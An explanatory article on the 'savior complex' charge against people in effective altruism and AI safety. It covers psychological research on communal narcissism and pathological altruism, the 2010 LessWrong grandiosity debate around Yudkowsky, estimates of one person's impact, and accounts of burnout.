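# The savior complex and its critics in effective altruism and AI safety

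## What a savior complex is and what psychologists have measured

A savior complex, or messiah complex, is the pattern of feeling personally responsible for rescuing other people or the world, often with one's self-worth at stake. It is a popular term, not a clinical diagnosis, and the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) has no entry for it. Some mental health professionals use the term, as Luftig observes in *Calibrating the messiah complex* (2017), but it has "no formal meaning in clinical psychology". Most people who look it up would probably not recognise themselves in it.

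Members and critics of effective altruism and AI safety, two overlapping communities, have applied the idea of a savior complex to people who work on preventing human extinction. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe. The critics charge that people in these communities overrate their own importance, that they burn out, and that their self-image distorts their decisions. Because the label covers several things, judging any of these charges requires knowing which one the critic means.

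### Four things under one label

A doctor during an epidemic may believe that tens of thousands of people will die without a vaccine, which is a belief about the stakes. She may also believe that her own work will decide whether the vaccine arrives in time, which is a belief about her share in the outcome. She may feel that she has no right to stop working, which is a felt duty. Finally, her self-worth may depend on rescuing people, so that she feels worthless on any day when she has rescued nobody.

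None of these implies the others. The doctor can be right about the death toll and badly wrong about her own role, or right about both and miserable. They also require different kinds of evidence. Epidemiologists can check her forecast, and her colleagues can check how much the vaccine depends on her, but whether she owes the public her weekends is a moral question. Grandiosity, meaning a belief in one's own importance or ability that far exceeds the evidence, appears mainly in her estimate of how much depends on her.

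Popular accounts focus on self-worth. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, ties the savior complex to low self-esteem and a lack of confidence. It distinguishes saviors, who believe in a noble cause and feel validated by helping, from people with a martyr complex, who keep sacrificing for others and end up depleted. Questionnaire studies support the link with low self-esteem for one kind of helper and contradict it for another.

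A savior complex is also different from a religious delusion. *Messianic delusions* (Morra and Franzek, 2018) defines such delusions as false beliefs of being the savior of mankind, which a clinician can establish by interviewing the patient. Clinicians report them most often in patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Some writers use "messiah complex" for this condition too. A person who overrates her part in stopping an epidemic is mistaken about cause and effect, but she does not think she is the messiah.

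Ordinary ambition is a wish to achieve something large. An ambitious scientist who abandons a project may be disappointed without feeling that she has failed the people it would have helped, or that she is worth less as a person. The "white savior" critique is about race and power, and is aimed at white people who cast themselves as the rescuers of people of colour.

### The grandiose profile: communal narcissism

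Psychologists have measured two traits that come close to the popular idea. For a long time, research on narcissism dealt with people who support a grand view of themselves by claiming to be clever, talented or dominant. In *Communal Narcissism* (2012), Gebauer, Sedikides and colleagues proposed that some people satisfy the same needs for grandiosity, esteem, entitlement and power by being helpful or good. They tested this in five studies with 16 samples drawn from British and German universities and online volunteers.

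In the first study, 342 volunteers listed grandiose thoughts they sometimes had about themselves. Of the 950 thoughts the researchers could classify, 640 concerned ability or status and 310 concerned kindness, care or helpfulness. One participant wrote, "I will be the second Mother Theresa." Scores on the standard narcissism questionnaire correlated between .36 and .55 with the thoughts about ability but showed no reliable relation to the thoughts about kindness, so the questionnaire did not measure this second kind of grandiosity. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 one score does not help predict the other.)

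The researchers then turned the thoughts about kindness into a 16-item questionnaire, the Communal Narcissism Inventory. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Several items are domestic: "I am the most helpful person I know", "I am an amazing listener". Others could come from a caricature of a world-saver:

- "I am going to bring peace and justice to the world."
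- "I will be able to solve world poverty."
- "In the future I will be well known for solving the world's problems."

People who agreed with the domestic items also tended to agree with the world-saving ones, so all 16 measure a single trait. The average score was 3.76, a little below the midpoint of the scale, and scores were nearly normally distributed. When 322 students took the test again after eight weeks, their two scores correlated .71. Communal narcissism is thus a fairly stable trait that most people have to some degree. The inventory has no clinical cut-off, and its correlation with a questionnaire for narcissistic personality disorder was only .23. It correlated more strongly with the needs the theory predicts: grandiosity (.37), entitlement (.38) and the need for power (.47).

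A person with a high score may be describing herself accurately. The most helpful person in a circle of friends would score the same on that item as someone who only imagines being the most helpful. Gebauer and colleagues therefore looked for a test with answers they could check. They showed participants lists of names under headings such as humanitarian aid organisations and international health charities, and asked how familiar each name was. Most were real, like the Red Cross, but some were invented, like the "International Well-Being Fund".

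In three samples of 145 to 201 people, those who scored higher on communal narcissism claimed more familiarity with organisations and ideas that do not exist (standardised effects of .26, .26 and .18). High scorers knew no more than others about the real ones, and in one sample they knew slightly less (−.17). These effects are small, since a correlation of .26 accounts for about 7 percent of the differences between people, but the claims were false whatever the motive.

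The fifth study compared people's ratings of themselves with other people's ratings of them. First-year psychology students in Berlin rated their own agreeableness and conscientiousness and filled in the inventory. They then worked in small groups that met about once a week, and rated one another seven and fourteen weeks after the start. Complete data came from 106 students. Those who scored higher on communal narcissism tended to rate themselves higher (b = .69) and to be rated lower by their group (b = −.69). The second figure was the same at both dates.

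Gebauer and colleagues put both ratings into one regression, so the negative coefficient is for the group's rating with the self-rating held constant. Among students who rated themselves equally kind, those whose groups rated them lower were more narcissistic. The coefficient therefore reflects the gap between how kind students said they were and how kind their groups thought they were. For specific acts, such as listening attentively or praising others, the result was weaker at the first date (b = −.47) and no longer statistically significant by the second.

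None of this shows that communal narcissists do less good, and they may well do more visible good. Li and Zhang surveyed 675 students at three universities in north-east China for *Communal narcissism and internet altruistic behavior of Chinese college student* (2026). Communal narcissism correlated .58 with how much the students said they helped others online, such as by sharing information and giving guidance. It also correlated .45 with efforts to manage their online image, and those efforts correlated .65 with reported helping.

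The students reported their own helping, however, and one would expect communal narcissists to exaggerate theirs, so the .58 may reflect more helping, more boasting or both. Li and Zhang also collected all their data at one time, so they could not establish whether wanting a good image leads people to help. Even if they had proved that the motive was selfish, the people helped would be no worse off for it.

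### The self-neglecting profile: pathological altruism

Other helpers have no grand opinion of themselves. Pathological altruism is compulsive helping that harms the helper or the people being helped. Kaufman and Jauk (2020), in *Healthy Selfishness and Pathological Altruism*, built a ten-item scale to measure it and tested it on two groups of paid online workers, 370 in the first study and 891 in the second. Typical items are "I need to be needed" and "I have little time to myself because I am too busy helping everyone". Another describes an irresistible compulsion to help.

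High scorers reported more symptoms of depression, with correlations of .54 in the first study and .46 in the second. Their scores also correlated .53 with vulnerable narcissism, which involves shame, hypersensitivity and a hunger for admiration rather than open self-confidence. The researchers had expected a link, but a weaker one. In the second study, they also gave participants the Communal Narcissism Inventory, which allows a direct comparison.

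| Correlation with (891 people) | Communal narcissism | Pathological altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −.02 | .46 |
| Fear (of rejection, failure and the like) | .03 | .49 |
| Self-esteem | .33 | −.43 |
| Psychological well-being | .35 | −.21 |
| Grandiose narcissism | .54 | .13 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | .02 | .53 |
| Motive for power | .41 | .03 |

Pathological altruism and communal narcissism have little in common on most of these measures, and they are related to self-esteem and well-being in opposite ways. The Cleveland Clinic's explanation from low self-esteem fits the pathological altruist but not the communal narcissist, who tends to feel rather well. So a critic who calls somebody a savior and infers that he both thinks too highly of himself and is secretly wretched has combined two profiles that usually occur separately. Some people do score high on both traits, though, and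 the correlation between them was .26.

Kaufman and Jauk also asked why people help. In the two studies, pathological altruism correlated .63 and .48 with giving to avoid rejection, and close to zero with enjoying other people's growth. High scorers were more likely to agree that their helping sometimes harms others (.47 and .41). The researchers had tried that statement as a scale item but dropped it because too few people agreed with it. The finished scale therefore measures mostly harm to the helper, and the evidence of harm to others consists of the helpers' own impressions.

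These are all correlations between questionnaire answers. Compulsive helping might cause depression, but depressed people may also help more out of fear of rejection, or see the same amount of helping more negatively. Caring about others did not in itself correlate with low mood. People with what Kaufman and Jauk call healthy selfishness, who look after themselves and keep boundaries, reported fewer symptoms of depression (correlations of −.49 and −.50) and were somewhat more inclined to enjoy helping others grow.

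### Helper syndrome and the rescuer fantasy

An older theory combines both profiles in one person. In 1977 the German psychoanalyst Wolfgang Schmidbauer described a "helper syndrome" in people who deny their limits and keep their self-esteem stable by sacrificing time and energy for others. The gratitude of patients or clients feeds their narcissism, and they find it hard to express anger. Schmidbauer thought such people seek out the helping professions and then work in a way that leads to depression and heavy drinking.

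In *Helper Syndrome and Pathological Altruism in nurses*, Maringgele, Scherr and colleagues (2023) tested the theory in and around Salzburg during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared 447 nurses who had contact with COVID-19 patients with 295 people in other jobs, among them architects, hairdressers and cooks. Everyone rated the statement "I have Helper syndrome" from 0 to 5. Among the nurses, 29.5 percent chose 4 or 5, compared with 30.5 percent of the others. These were self-ratings rather than diagnoses.

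The comparison gave Schmidbauer's theory little support. Nurses had about the same well-being as the others and drank no more. The groups differed reliably on only one of the seven personality measures that the researchers had chosen to match the theory. Nurses were less openly aggressive, as Schmidbauer had predicted. But the self-declared helpers, whatever their job, scored far higher than the other participants on a selfless personality style and somewhat higher on a narcissistic one. On a short test of well-being, 95 of the 222 helpers scored low enough to suggest depression, compared with 145 of the 520 other participants.

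There is some evidence here for a type of person who resembles Schmidbauer's description, but almost none that such people are concentrated in a helping profession. Choosing to nurse the sick during an epidemic barely predicted whether someone would say they had the syndrome. That is a reason to be cautious about inferring a savior complex from a career in any other good cause.

Circumstances may matter as much as character. *Responding to the Psychological Needs of Health Workers During Pandemic* (Cherepanov, 2020) describes three fantasies among health workers. In the "rescuer fantasy", workers feel that they alone have the mission of saving lives. In the related "Superman" fantasy, they believe that nobody else can solve the problem, offer quick fixes and may look for problems to fix. Workers with either fantasy wrongly believe they are irreplaceable and have a low opinion of other people's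 ability to decide for themselves. In the "helper's fantasy", workers expect gratitude and are hurt when patients respond with anger.

Cherepanov attributes these fantasies to the volume of work and to emotional over-engagement in an emergency. If so, a fairly ordinary person could develop them under pressure and later lose them. Cherepanov bases this explanation on long experience with aid workers in places such as Chechnya, Kosovo and Liberia, not on measurements. Several responders told Cherepanov that they disliked being called heroes because the praise added to the pressure, which fits the stereotype poorly.

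None of these researchers gave their scales to effective altruists or AI-safety workers as a group. Their participants were students, nurses, people in other jobs in Salzburg, and online volunteers or paid workers. The items about solving the world's problems sound like things people in those communities might say, but nobody knows how they would answer or whether high scores among them would go with the same false claims. The two main questionnaires measure how people see themselves and why they help. No item concerns the size of a danger, so a score can't show that a person is wrong about the stakes.

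### The communities and heroic responsibility

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Effective altruists also work on global poverty and animal welfare, but many of them give priority to existential risk because it threatens so many present and future lives. Much of the early concern about AI developed in the rationalist community, the people and groups around the internet forum LessWrong. LessWrong's founder, the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s.

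Yudkowsky also gave these communities their best-known phrase for the duty to act, "heroic responsibility". He introduces it in chapter 75 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his fan fiction novel about a Harry with a scientific education. Harry tells Hermione that whoever takes on this responsibility is answerable for the outcome, even if someone else was supposed to act. Hermione thinks she has done her part once she reports a problem to Professor McGonagall. Harry replies that she is still responsible for what happens: "no matter what, it's always your fault". He doesn't accept school rules, someone else being in charge, or having tried one's best as excuses.

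LessWrong's entry *Heroic Responsibility*, last edited in December 2020, turns the speech into a general definition of heroic responsibility as the responsibility to get a job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others. Some LessWrong users have since restated the idea in more everyday terms, applying it to an employee who sees a task through without needing further attention from the boss. Some also warn that it is a mistake to take heroic responsibility for everything, or to act as if nobody else could take it.

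Heroic responsibility is plainly a felt duty, one of the four components of a savior complex. It does not require believing that one is unusually gifted, since Harry demands it of Hermione as well as of himself. It also does not require one's worth to depend on rescuing others, although a person who takes "always your fault" literally may find it hard to keep the two apart. That person risks overresponsibility, which means feeling answerable for outcomes one cannot control. Harry's demand helps a student who might otherwise tell a teacher about a problem and leave it there, but someone who applies it to the survival of humanity will never reach a point at which the job is done.

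Effective altruists disagree about heroic responsibility. A contributor to *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, likes the passage from the novel but rejects the framing that everything is one's own fault. The contributor treats responsibility as a useful tool for coordinating people, tries to take the most helpful action regardless of whose responsibility it is, and sees no strong evidence that heroic responsibility does more harm than good.

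## Is it grandiose to think you might help save the world?

A person can accept heroic responsibility and still expect to fail, because the duty is about how hard she must try, whatever her chances. The charge of grandiosity is about how much she thinks depends on her. A LessWrong contributor brought this charge against Yudkowsky in 2010, and the two sides then argued over probabilities. At the time, Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It hoped to design a "Friendly AI", an advanced AI that would reliably act in humanity's interests.

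### The charge of 2010

The critic began by arguing that people enjoy thinking well of themselves, so they fit whatever they learn into the story that flatters them most. As an example, he said that in high school he had believed God planned for him to save the human race, a belief he later called an extreme delusion of grandeur. He had also made the opposite mistake, for years giving other people's careless opinions more weight than they deserved.

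The critic then argued that the modern world is too complicated for anyone, however talented, to have good reason to think himself the most important person in history before he has visibly and decisively changed its course. Anyone who believes it sooner, he concluded, must be deluded. He suspected Yudkowsky of believing it, mainly because Yudkowsky had not denied it when it was suggested. That is weak evidence, and the critic became less sure after a reader pointed him to an essay in which Yudkowsky doubted his own abilities.

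As a remedy, the critic proposed that people take pride in self-doubt. Someone proud of questioning himself loses less when he learns that he is not as gifted as he thought, because accepting the news is also an achievement. Yudkowsky had advised readers not to take pride in confessing their biases, since a person who is proud of a flaw may be reluctant to give it up. Both can be right, because pride in changing one's mind rewards correcting an error rather than just admitting to a bias. In 2014 the critic added a note saying that his post had needlessly negative connotations and that he would now frame it differently. He also said that his criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

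The claim about evidence is too strong for work that prevents disasters, because success may leave no visible result. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. While he was deciding, he had excellent reason to think that a great deal depended on him, although he had not yet changed anything. But his reason was that he was the officer on duty, and a person who writes about AI on the internet has no comparable proof that the decision will fall to them.

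The argument also aims at an extreme belief that few people hold. Another LessWrong user responded with some imaginary speakers who take progressively grander views of themselves:

- One thinks her project may greatly affect society. She is unlikely to be a key person in it, given the other fine minds involved, but she might be.
- One thinks he is the greatest mind in his field. He accepts that many other able people are working on the problem and that the danger may never materialise, but he sees a real possibility that he will be the critical person.
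- One thinks his project will save a nearly infinite number of universes and that only he can complete it, whatever other people's credentials or intelligence.

The user judged the woman who might be a key person "probably sane", and the self-declared greatest mind "possibly sane". The critic's argument doesn't apply to the woman, since she claims no special importance. The self-declared greatest mind's colleagues can check his claim against their work and his. But the man who thinks only he can do it has ruled out learning from other people's success. He is grandiose because he thinks he is irreplaceable, and he would be just as grandiose if he were trying to save a village.

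### Forbidden conclusions and the "hero license"

Yudkowsky replied that the critic had ruled out certain conclusions on psychological grounds and then used this rule to settle questions of fact. If advanced AI were dangerous and only one small group were doing the work needed to make it safe, the group's members would be right to think their work extremely important, even if they sounded like cranks. Finding out whether they are right requires looking at AI and at who is working on it.

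This refutes the claim that nobody could have good reason for such a belief. A more moderate critic can still point out that many more people believe they will change history than ever do, and ask for strong evidence before believing the next person who says so. Such a critic starts with a low probability that the person is right, which evidence can raise.

Yudkowsky (2017) also attacked the moderate version in *Hero Licensing*, through an imaginary conversation set in 2010 between his younger self and a sceptic called Pat Modesto. They discuss whether his Harry Potter novel could become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 such stories on the main fan fiction site. Pat puts the chance at about 1 in 1,000, and the younger Yudkowsky at about 1 in 10. When Pat asks what he has already written that would justify such a figure, the younger Yudkowsky accuses Pat of "demanding to see my hero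 license", meaning asking someone who announces an ambitious plan to prove that they already have the standing for it.

He objects that the demand does not separate people who will succeed from people who will fail. Albert Einstein was an unknown patent examiner until 1905. While writing his *General Theory*, John Maynard Keynes told George Bernard Shaw he was quite sure the book would largely revolutionise the way the world thinks about economics. Keynes was right, but a crank could have sent the same letter. Shaw would have had to read the manuscript to tell the difference, because confidence is no better a guide than status.

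Pat also appeals to reference-class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar projects. Yudkowsky objects that almost any project belongs to some class that mostly fails, so a sceptic can choose that class. He prefers to estimate the odds directly and to practise on questions with known answers. On a test of ten questions, he gave a range for each answer that he was 90 percent sure contained the true value. One true value fell outside its range, which is the expected number at that level of confidence.

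Ten questions are too few to show much, because someone whose ranges contained the truth only 80 percent of the time would do at least as well in more than a third of attempts. The novel did become the most reviewed story on the site, but Yudkowsky already knew this when he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, and he wrote Pat's lines too. A single success that he picked afterwards cannot show how often his long shots succeed.

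### One in a billion or one in ten thousand

The 2010 critic put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in creating a Friendly AI at less than one in a billion. A commenter replied with a rough estimate based on three guesses. The commenter gave a 10 percent chance that the world could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, within a few decades, and, if it could, a 1 percent chance that a team of "supergeniuses" could build a friendly one first. The commenter gave Yudkowsky a separate 10 percent chance of assembling such a team.

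0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The commenter did not need the critic to accept this. If the critic gave it only a one-tenth chance of being the right model, and kept nine-tenths of his confidence in one in a billion, the combined estimate would be:

(0.9 × 0.000000001) + (0.1 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The larger figure accounts for nearly all of the result. To keep the estimate of one in a billion, the critic would have to be almost certain that every more hopeful model was wrong. A different commenter worked backwards from the critic's figure, assuming only a 1 percent chance of AGI in the near future and ten critical roles given at random to people as well qualified as Yudkowsky. For his chance to be as low as one in a billion, there would have to be 100 million such people. The commenter counted 3.3 million people in all computing and mathematical occupations,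 hardly any of whom had heard of Friendly AI.

The critic answered that a calculation like the first could justify nearly anything. He also rejected the random draw, because mathematicians differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude and he expected the same of AI researchers. If so, a few exceptionally talented people might take all the critical roles, and he doubted that the institute's staff were among them. These are reasonable objections to an estimate of one in 10,000, but they do not justify one in a billion. The critic had accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence and then given an extremely confident estimate of his own. He later declined to offer a new figure until he had learned more.

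*Hero Licensing* warns against this kind of calculation. Pat multiplies four guesses (80, 50, 25 and 50 percent) and gets 5 percent for the novel. Yudkowsky points out that every added factor shrinks the answer. The factors also affect one another, and a project can often recover from a failure at one step. All of this applies to the 2010 estimate. For instance, a gifted team would be easier to recruit if AGI looked close. But the guesses could just as easily be too high, so the calculation is better evidence that one in a billion was overconfident than of what the chance really was.

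Even very small odds can justify the work. If playing a critical role would save eight billion lives, a 1 in 100,000 chance of playing it would save 80,000 lives on average. Someone with that chance could devote her career to the problem and still be correct to expect, with 99.999 percent certainty, that she will not be the savior. She would be grandiose if she found the stakes so inspiring that she lost sight of those odds.

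Yudkowsky does not use this defence. When Pat suggests that he might consider the novel worth writing for a 0.0001 percent chance of success, his younger self replies, "I never say that. Ever." He plans for outcomes that he thinks have a fair chance. He therefore avoids the objection that tiny probabilities of enormous benefits can justify any project. But he has to rate his own prospects higher than someone who accepts long odds does, and the charge of grandiosity is about that estimate.

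### One more person in a larger field

In 2010 hardly anyone else was doing this work. Pat names only Yudkowsky's group and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as having a reasonable claim to be working on AI alignment, the problem of making very capable AI pursue the goals its operators intend. By 2025 AI-safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. This count leaves out many academics who do safety research under another name. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The field is tiny by either estimate, but a newcomer now joins at least a few hundred people instead of a couple of dozen.

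Newcomers sometimes estimate their contribution by dividing the chance that the whole field prevents a disaster by the number of people working in it. This gives the average impact, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know the marginal impact, which is the difference one more person makes. The marginal impact is usually lower because the first people in a field take up the most promising work. A field of 1,000 people is more likely to succeed than a field of 500, but probably not twice as likely.

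To see the size of the gap, suppose each doubling of the field, starting from one person, lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

| People in the field | Average reduction per person | Reduction from one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 216 in 100,000 | 70 in 100,000 |
| 1,100 | 9.2 in 100,000 | 1.3 in 100,000 |

A person joining the field of 1,100 people would overrate herself sevenfold if she judged her own impact by the field's average. She would overrate herself more than fiftyfold if she compared herself with the pioneers, who joined when the field had 20 people. She could make either mistake without being vain, and both are small compared with the 100,000-fold difference between one in a billion and one in 10,000.

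Real fields do not follow such a smooth curve. A team may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size, and then one more member could be worth more than the average. A few researchers may also produce most of the results, in which case the typical recruit contributes less than the average and an exceptional one far more. A newcomer can reasonably treat herself as a random draw from the people who join until she has a track record, which she should then use instead.

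### Saviors in religion

All these estimates assume that the danger is real. In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) questioned that assumption by comparing the case for AI safety to religious prophecy. In his comparison, a man announces that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years and perhaps in 20. If people prepare, they will enjoy heaven on earth, but otherwise everyone may die. Briggs argued that this becomes the usual argument for large investments in alignment research if God is replaced with a superintelligent AI. He gave arguments of this form almost no weight because humanity has heard many such claims and all have been wrong so far. He also noticed that effective altruists pledge their devotion, give away a fixed part of their income, keep special diets and gather to discuss key texts. He thought it unsurprising that such a community would hope for a messiah.

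Readers replied that the answer depends on which earlier predictions one counts. A physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming would have sounded much like the man in the story, as would a doctor who wanted to close off a province in January 2020 because of a new virus. An Aztec scout who reported strangers in giant boats in 1519 was describing the end of his civilisation. These examples are as selective as the religious ones, because the readers knew how they turned out when they chose them. Every prediction of human extinction has failed so far, but this is trivial because nobody would be left to record a success.

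The comparison therefore justifies some initial suspicion, but it cannot replace examining the technology. Briggs nearly said this himself. He said he had not been trying to talk anyone out of worrying about AI, and later added that people raised in Christian or similar cultures may simply use messianic language to describe their hopes and fears. He still rejected the messianic claims, but warned against concluding that AI therefore needs no attention.

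His argument is about the stakes, not about any individual's share in the outcome. The messiah in his story is the AI, and the safety researchers are among those preparing for its arrival. A Christian who prepares for the Second Coming does not think that she is Christ. But the analogy is weakened by the fact that in most religious prophecies God decides how things end, whereas people who worry about extinction think that only human beings can prevent it. This also leaves the role of savior open to a person, while in the religious version it is already taken.

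### Motives, beliefs and impressions

The 2010 critic was probably right that a flattering story attracts people. One LessWrong user recognised himself in the description. He wrote that these ideas drew him mostly because they made him, as an AI researcher, "not just a hero, but a superhero", who might save the world almost single-handedly. That appeal explains why he believed in the danger, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller.

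If a chemist who longs to be famous announces that a town's water is poisoned, the town can find out by testing the water. If nobody can test it and the town has only his word, his motive does matter, because he might have said the same about clean water. His word is then weak evidence, but discounting it leaves the townspeople where they were before he spoke and doesn't show that the water is safe.

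The same distinction applies to people who work on existential risk. Anyone can check their published arguments about AI without knowing whether they enjoy making them. Their estimates of their own talent are harder to check. In *Hero Licensing* the younger Yudkowsky admits that his 10 percent comes from an intuition he cannot pass on to Pat. An outsider has good reason to discount an estimate like that, since vanity could also have produced it. One participant in the 2010 discussion thought it pointless to diagnose anybody and complained that the institute had not put its ideas before outside scientists. Others answered with a list of its academic papers. This was a more useful argument because people could read the papers.

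Critics can also misjudge what they see. In *Too Good to be Liked?*, Boileau, Grüning and Bless (2021) asked 147 people, nearly all students and nine in ten of them women, to read a newspaper article about a student called Lisa. In one version, Lisa helped disabled people and disadvantaged children, cared about the environment and was a loyal friend. In the other, she was an ordinary student with side jobs and travel plans. The researchers told some participants that Lisa had put herself forward for the article and already given many interviews. They told the rest that her friends had suggested her, she had never given an interview and she wanted to remain anonymous.

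Participants then rated Lisa's communal narcissism, presumably on the same scale of 1 to 9 used for liking. The modest, helpful Lisa scored 5.91 on average, compared with 4.23 for the modest, ordinary one. When the helpful Lisa had sought publicity, she scored 7.71. Even when both had asked for anonymity, participants thought the helpful Lisa was less modest than the ordinary one (3.75 against 5.04). They accepted that she had done good deeds, and rated her as more helpful and more competent.

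They also liked the helpful Lisa less, though the difference was statistically reliable only when she had sought publicity. In an earlier experiment with 253 people, Boileau and colleagues found that participants disliked her more if they knew they would have to rate themselves on the same questions afterwards. Do-gooders may therefore irritate people partly because they invite an unwelcome comparison.

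An observer who senses a savior complex in somebody may thus be reacting partly to that person's good works. Earlier research cited by Boileau and colleagues found that communal narcissists report helping more than other people do but don't actually help more. If that is right, good works are poor evidence of narcissism. The experiment can't show how often observers misjudge real people, because Lisa was fictional and had no true level of narcissism. The participants' suspicion also had some basis, since one of the statements they rated was that Lisa wants others to see that she makes the world a better place, and even the modest Lisa had appeared in a newspaper.

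## Feeling responsible for the world, and burning out

A person can judge her own influence correctly and still feel that everything depends on her. A researcher may accept that she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of playing a critical role in humanity's survival, yet lie awake because she left work at six. Her estimate is modest, so grandiosity doesn't explain her distress. Many effective altruists blame a sense of duty, which they say leads to burnout, a term they use for anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function.

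### When responsibility exceeds power

In the proposed mechanism, a researcher who believes billions of lives are in danger never feels she has done enough, because any effort looks small beside the stakes. An evening off feels like abandoning people she might have saved. She also has little power over the outcome, which depends on governments, companies and thousands of strangers. One LessWrong commenter thought that this mismatch between responsibility and power causes burnout in ordinary office jobs too, because people's efforts seem pointless when they feel responsible for a result but have no power over it. Because the researcher believed that trying hard enough would remove the danger, she concludes that something is wrong with her when it remains.

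Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI. In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, she describes getting angry with herself for failing to persuade more people, because she feels she ought to be able to. This sense of responsibility feels like compassion and duty, but she calls it "a delusion of omnipotence". She imagines a finish line just out of reach and counts every day she doesn't cross it as her own failure. When she remembers that the danger is not her fault, she usually cries, because everyone she wants to protect could die even if she does her best. A few minutes later she feels calm and carries on, because she wants to protect them.

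"Omnipotence" is a strong word for this. Elmore knows that many people have to act well to prevent a catastrophe, and that they may fail even then. Her feeling contradicts this belief, which may be why she often has to remind herself of the belief.

She also argues for steady work on practical grounds. Some newcomers to PauseAI US become impatient with protests, which start small and need many people to cooperate. They would rather hope for a viral video, which one person can make in days, but she expects a video to achieve much less. Because she plans several years ahead, some tell her she isn't taking the danger seriously. She suspects people repeat "three years" to themselves partly because it limits how long they will have to endure the strain.

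A reader asked her whether nobody should work on the possibility that dangerous AI arrives very soon. She asked in return whether such people are really working on it or just panicking. That is a good answer to someone who is panicking, but not to someone with a useful project that fits into three years. Very long hours could make sense then, if the person can keep them up until the project is finished.

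### An unlimited duty in practice

One of the founders of EA Global, the movement's main conference series, lived for years as if his duty to help others had no limit. He discovered effective altruism in 2013 through the philosopher Peter Singer, who asks his students whether they would have to rescue a child from a shallow pond if it meant muddying their clothes and missing a class. An article then persuaded him to measure money in children's lives, at about $800 per life. He had little money but could raise $800 in perhaps two hours, so he concluded that spending those two hours watching a film would make him a murderer.

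He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends. He gave up art, live music, old friends, romance and phone calls to his mother, and looked down on effective altruists who still cooked elaborate dinners. He asked the article's writer for a sequel about the value of time. The writer declined and warned him that nobody can do effective things all the time without going crazy.

In his calculation, he mistook the average value of an hour for its marginal value. He assumed that a fourteenth hour of fundraising would bring in as much as the first and leave him no worse off the next day.

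After a couple of years he ran out of energy. Then he heard that even Elon Musk made time for fun, so he returned to films, poetry and dancing, but only to restore himself for work. Even while dancing he wondered how to do it usefully, and none of it refreshed him. He left a start-up he had co-founded, mostly by failing to turn up, and spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses, at times wanting to die. He tried therapy, medication, exercise and meditation, but was afraid that if they worked he would have to go back.

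He began to recover when he asked where his obligation came from. He didn't believe that God, physics or society had imposed it. He imagined that the universe had declared him good no matter what he did, and asked himself whether he would still want to rescue the child. He would, and 96 percent of the 697 people who answered a similar question on Twitter said they would too. He decided that he had been using guilt to force himself to do what he already wanted. Helping people could then be one of several things he valued for their own sake, along with love and music.

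The poll was about a child drowning in front of the respondent, so it is poor evidence that people would give up their money or weekends for distant strangers without a sense of duty. His solution also depends on a disputed view of morality, since many philosophers think we have obligations whether or not we want to fulfil them.

A person can accept a duty to help others without burning out. *The philosophy paper that haunted me* is a personal account of burnout by an activist who had tied activism to self-worth and had learned in childhood to keep "taking one for the team". The activist no longer relies on guilt but still agrees with Singer that we should prevent suffering when we can do so without significant sacrifice, which leaves room for rest.

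### Why people stay, and what they give up

Long hours alone explain little about burnout, since some people thrive on 70 hours a week and others wear out on 35. One effective altruist who had burned out wrote that people who get too little from a job normally feel bad and leave, and asked why some stay until they collapse. The writer's answer was that the job has become part of their identity and they believe they are indispensable. Colleagues tell them that the mission could not do without them, and they hear that leaving would be a betrayal. For about two years the writer's own job got a little better and then worse again, until one day the writer sat down in the office, tried to start work and could not.

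More holidays would not have solved this, because the writer would have recovered only enough to return to the same situation. The writer advises people to ask themselves whether they could leave, even if they have no plans to. Anyone who finds the idea unthinkable should ask the people above them for a contingency plan, and a chief executive can ask the board. Such a plan also tests the employee's belief that they are irreplaceable, since that belief is wrong if the organisation can write down who would take over.

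*My Model Of EA Burnout* (2023) traces burnout further back, to the goals people abandon when they join effective altruism. It describes someone who values novelty, beauty, comfort and excitement as well as other people's well-being. After learning about global catastrophes, this person decides to value impact, calibration and collaboration, and changes career, friends and hobbies to match. But in this model, values are the drives that move someone to act, and nobody acquires a drive by deciding that it would be useful. After years of neglecting their real values, the person can hardly do anything. The proposed remedy is to build a life around those values, with novels, rock climbing or whole weekends of board games, and to give any leftover energy to impact. A job that satisfies more of those values would also help.

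The writer who proposed the model has mostly recovered from burnout but thinks recovery takes years, perhaps a decade. The writer later added that the model is incomplete. The model also allows for people who flourish. One reader imagined a man called Bob, whose strongest values really are impact and the well-being of others, and who feels more motivated than ever after joining the movement.

The explanations overlap, but they disagree about who is most at risk.

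| Explanation | Who should burn out | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Overresponsibility | Someone who feels answerable for results she can't control, even if she loves the work | Judging herself by her next step, not by the final outcome |
| Feeling unable to leave | Someone in a draining job who thinks it would fail without her | A plan for her departure, or a new job |
| Neglected values | Someone who gave up what used to motivate her, even if she has power and could quit | Taking it up again, or a role that suits her better |

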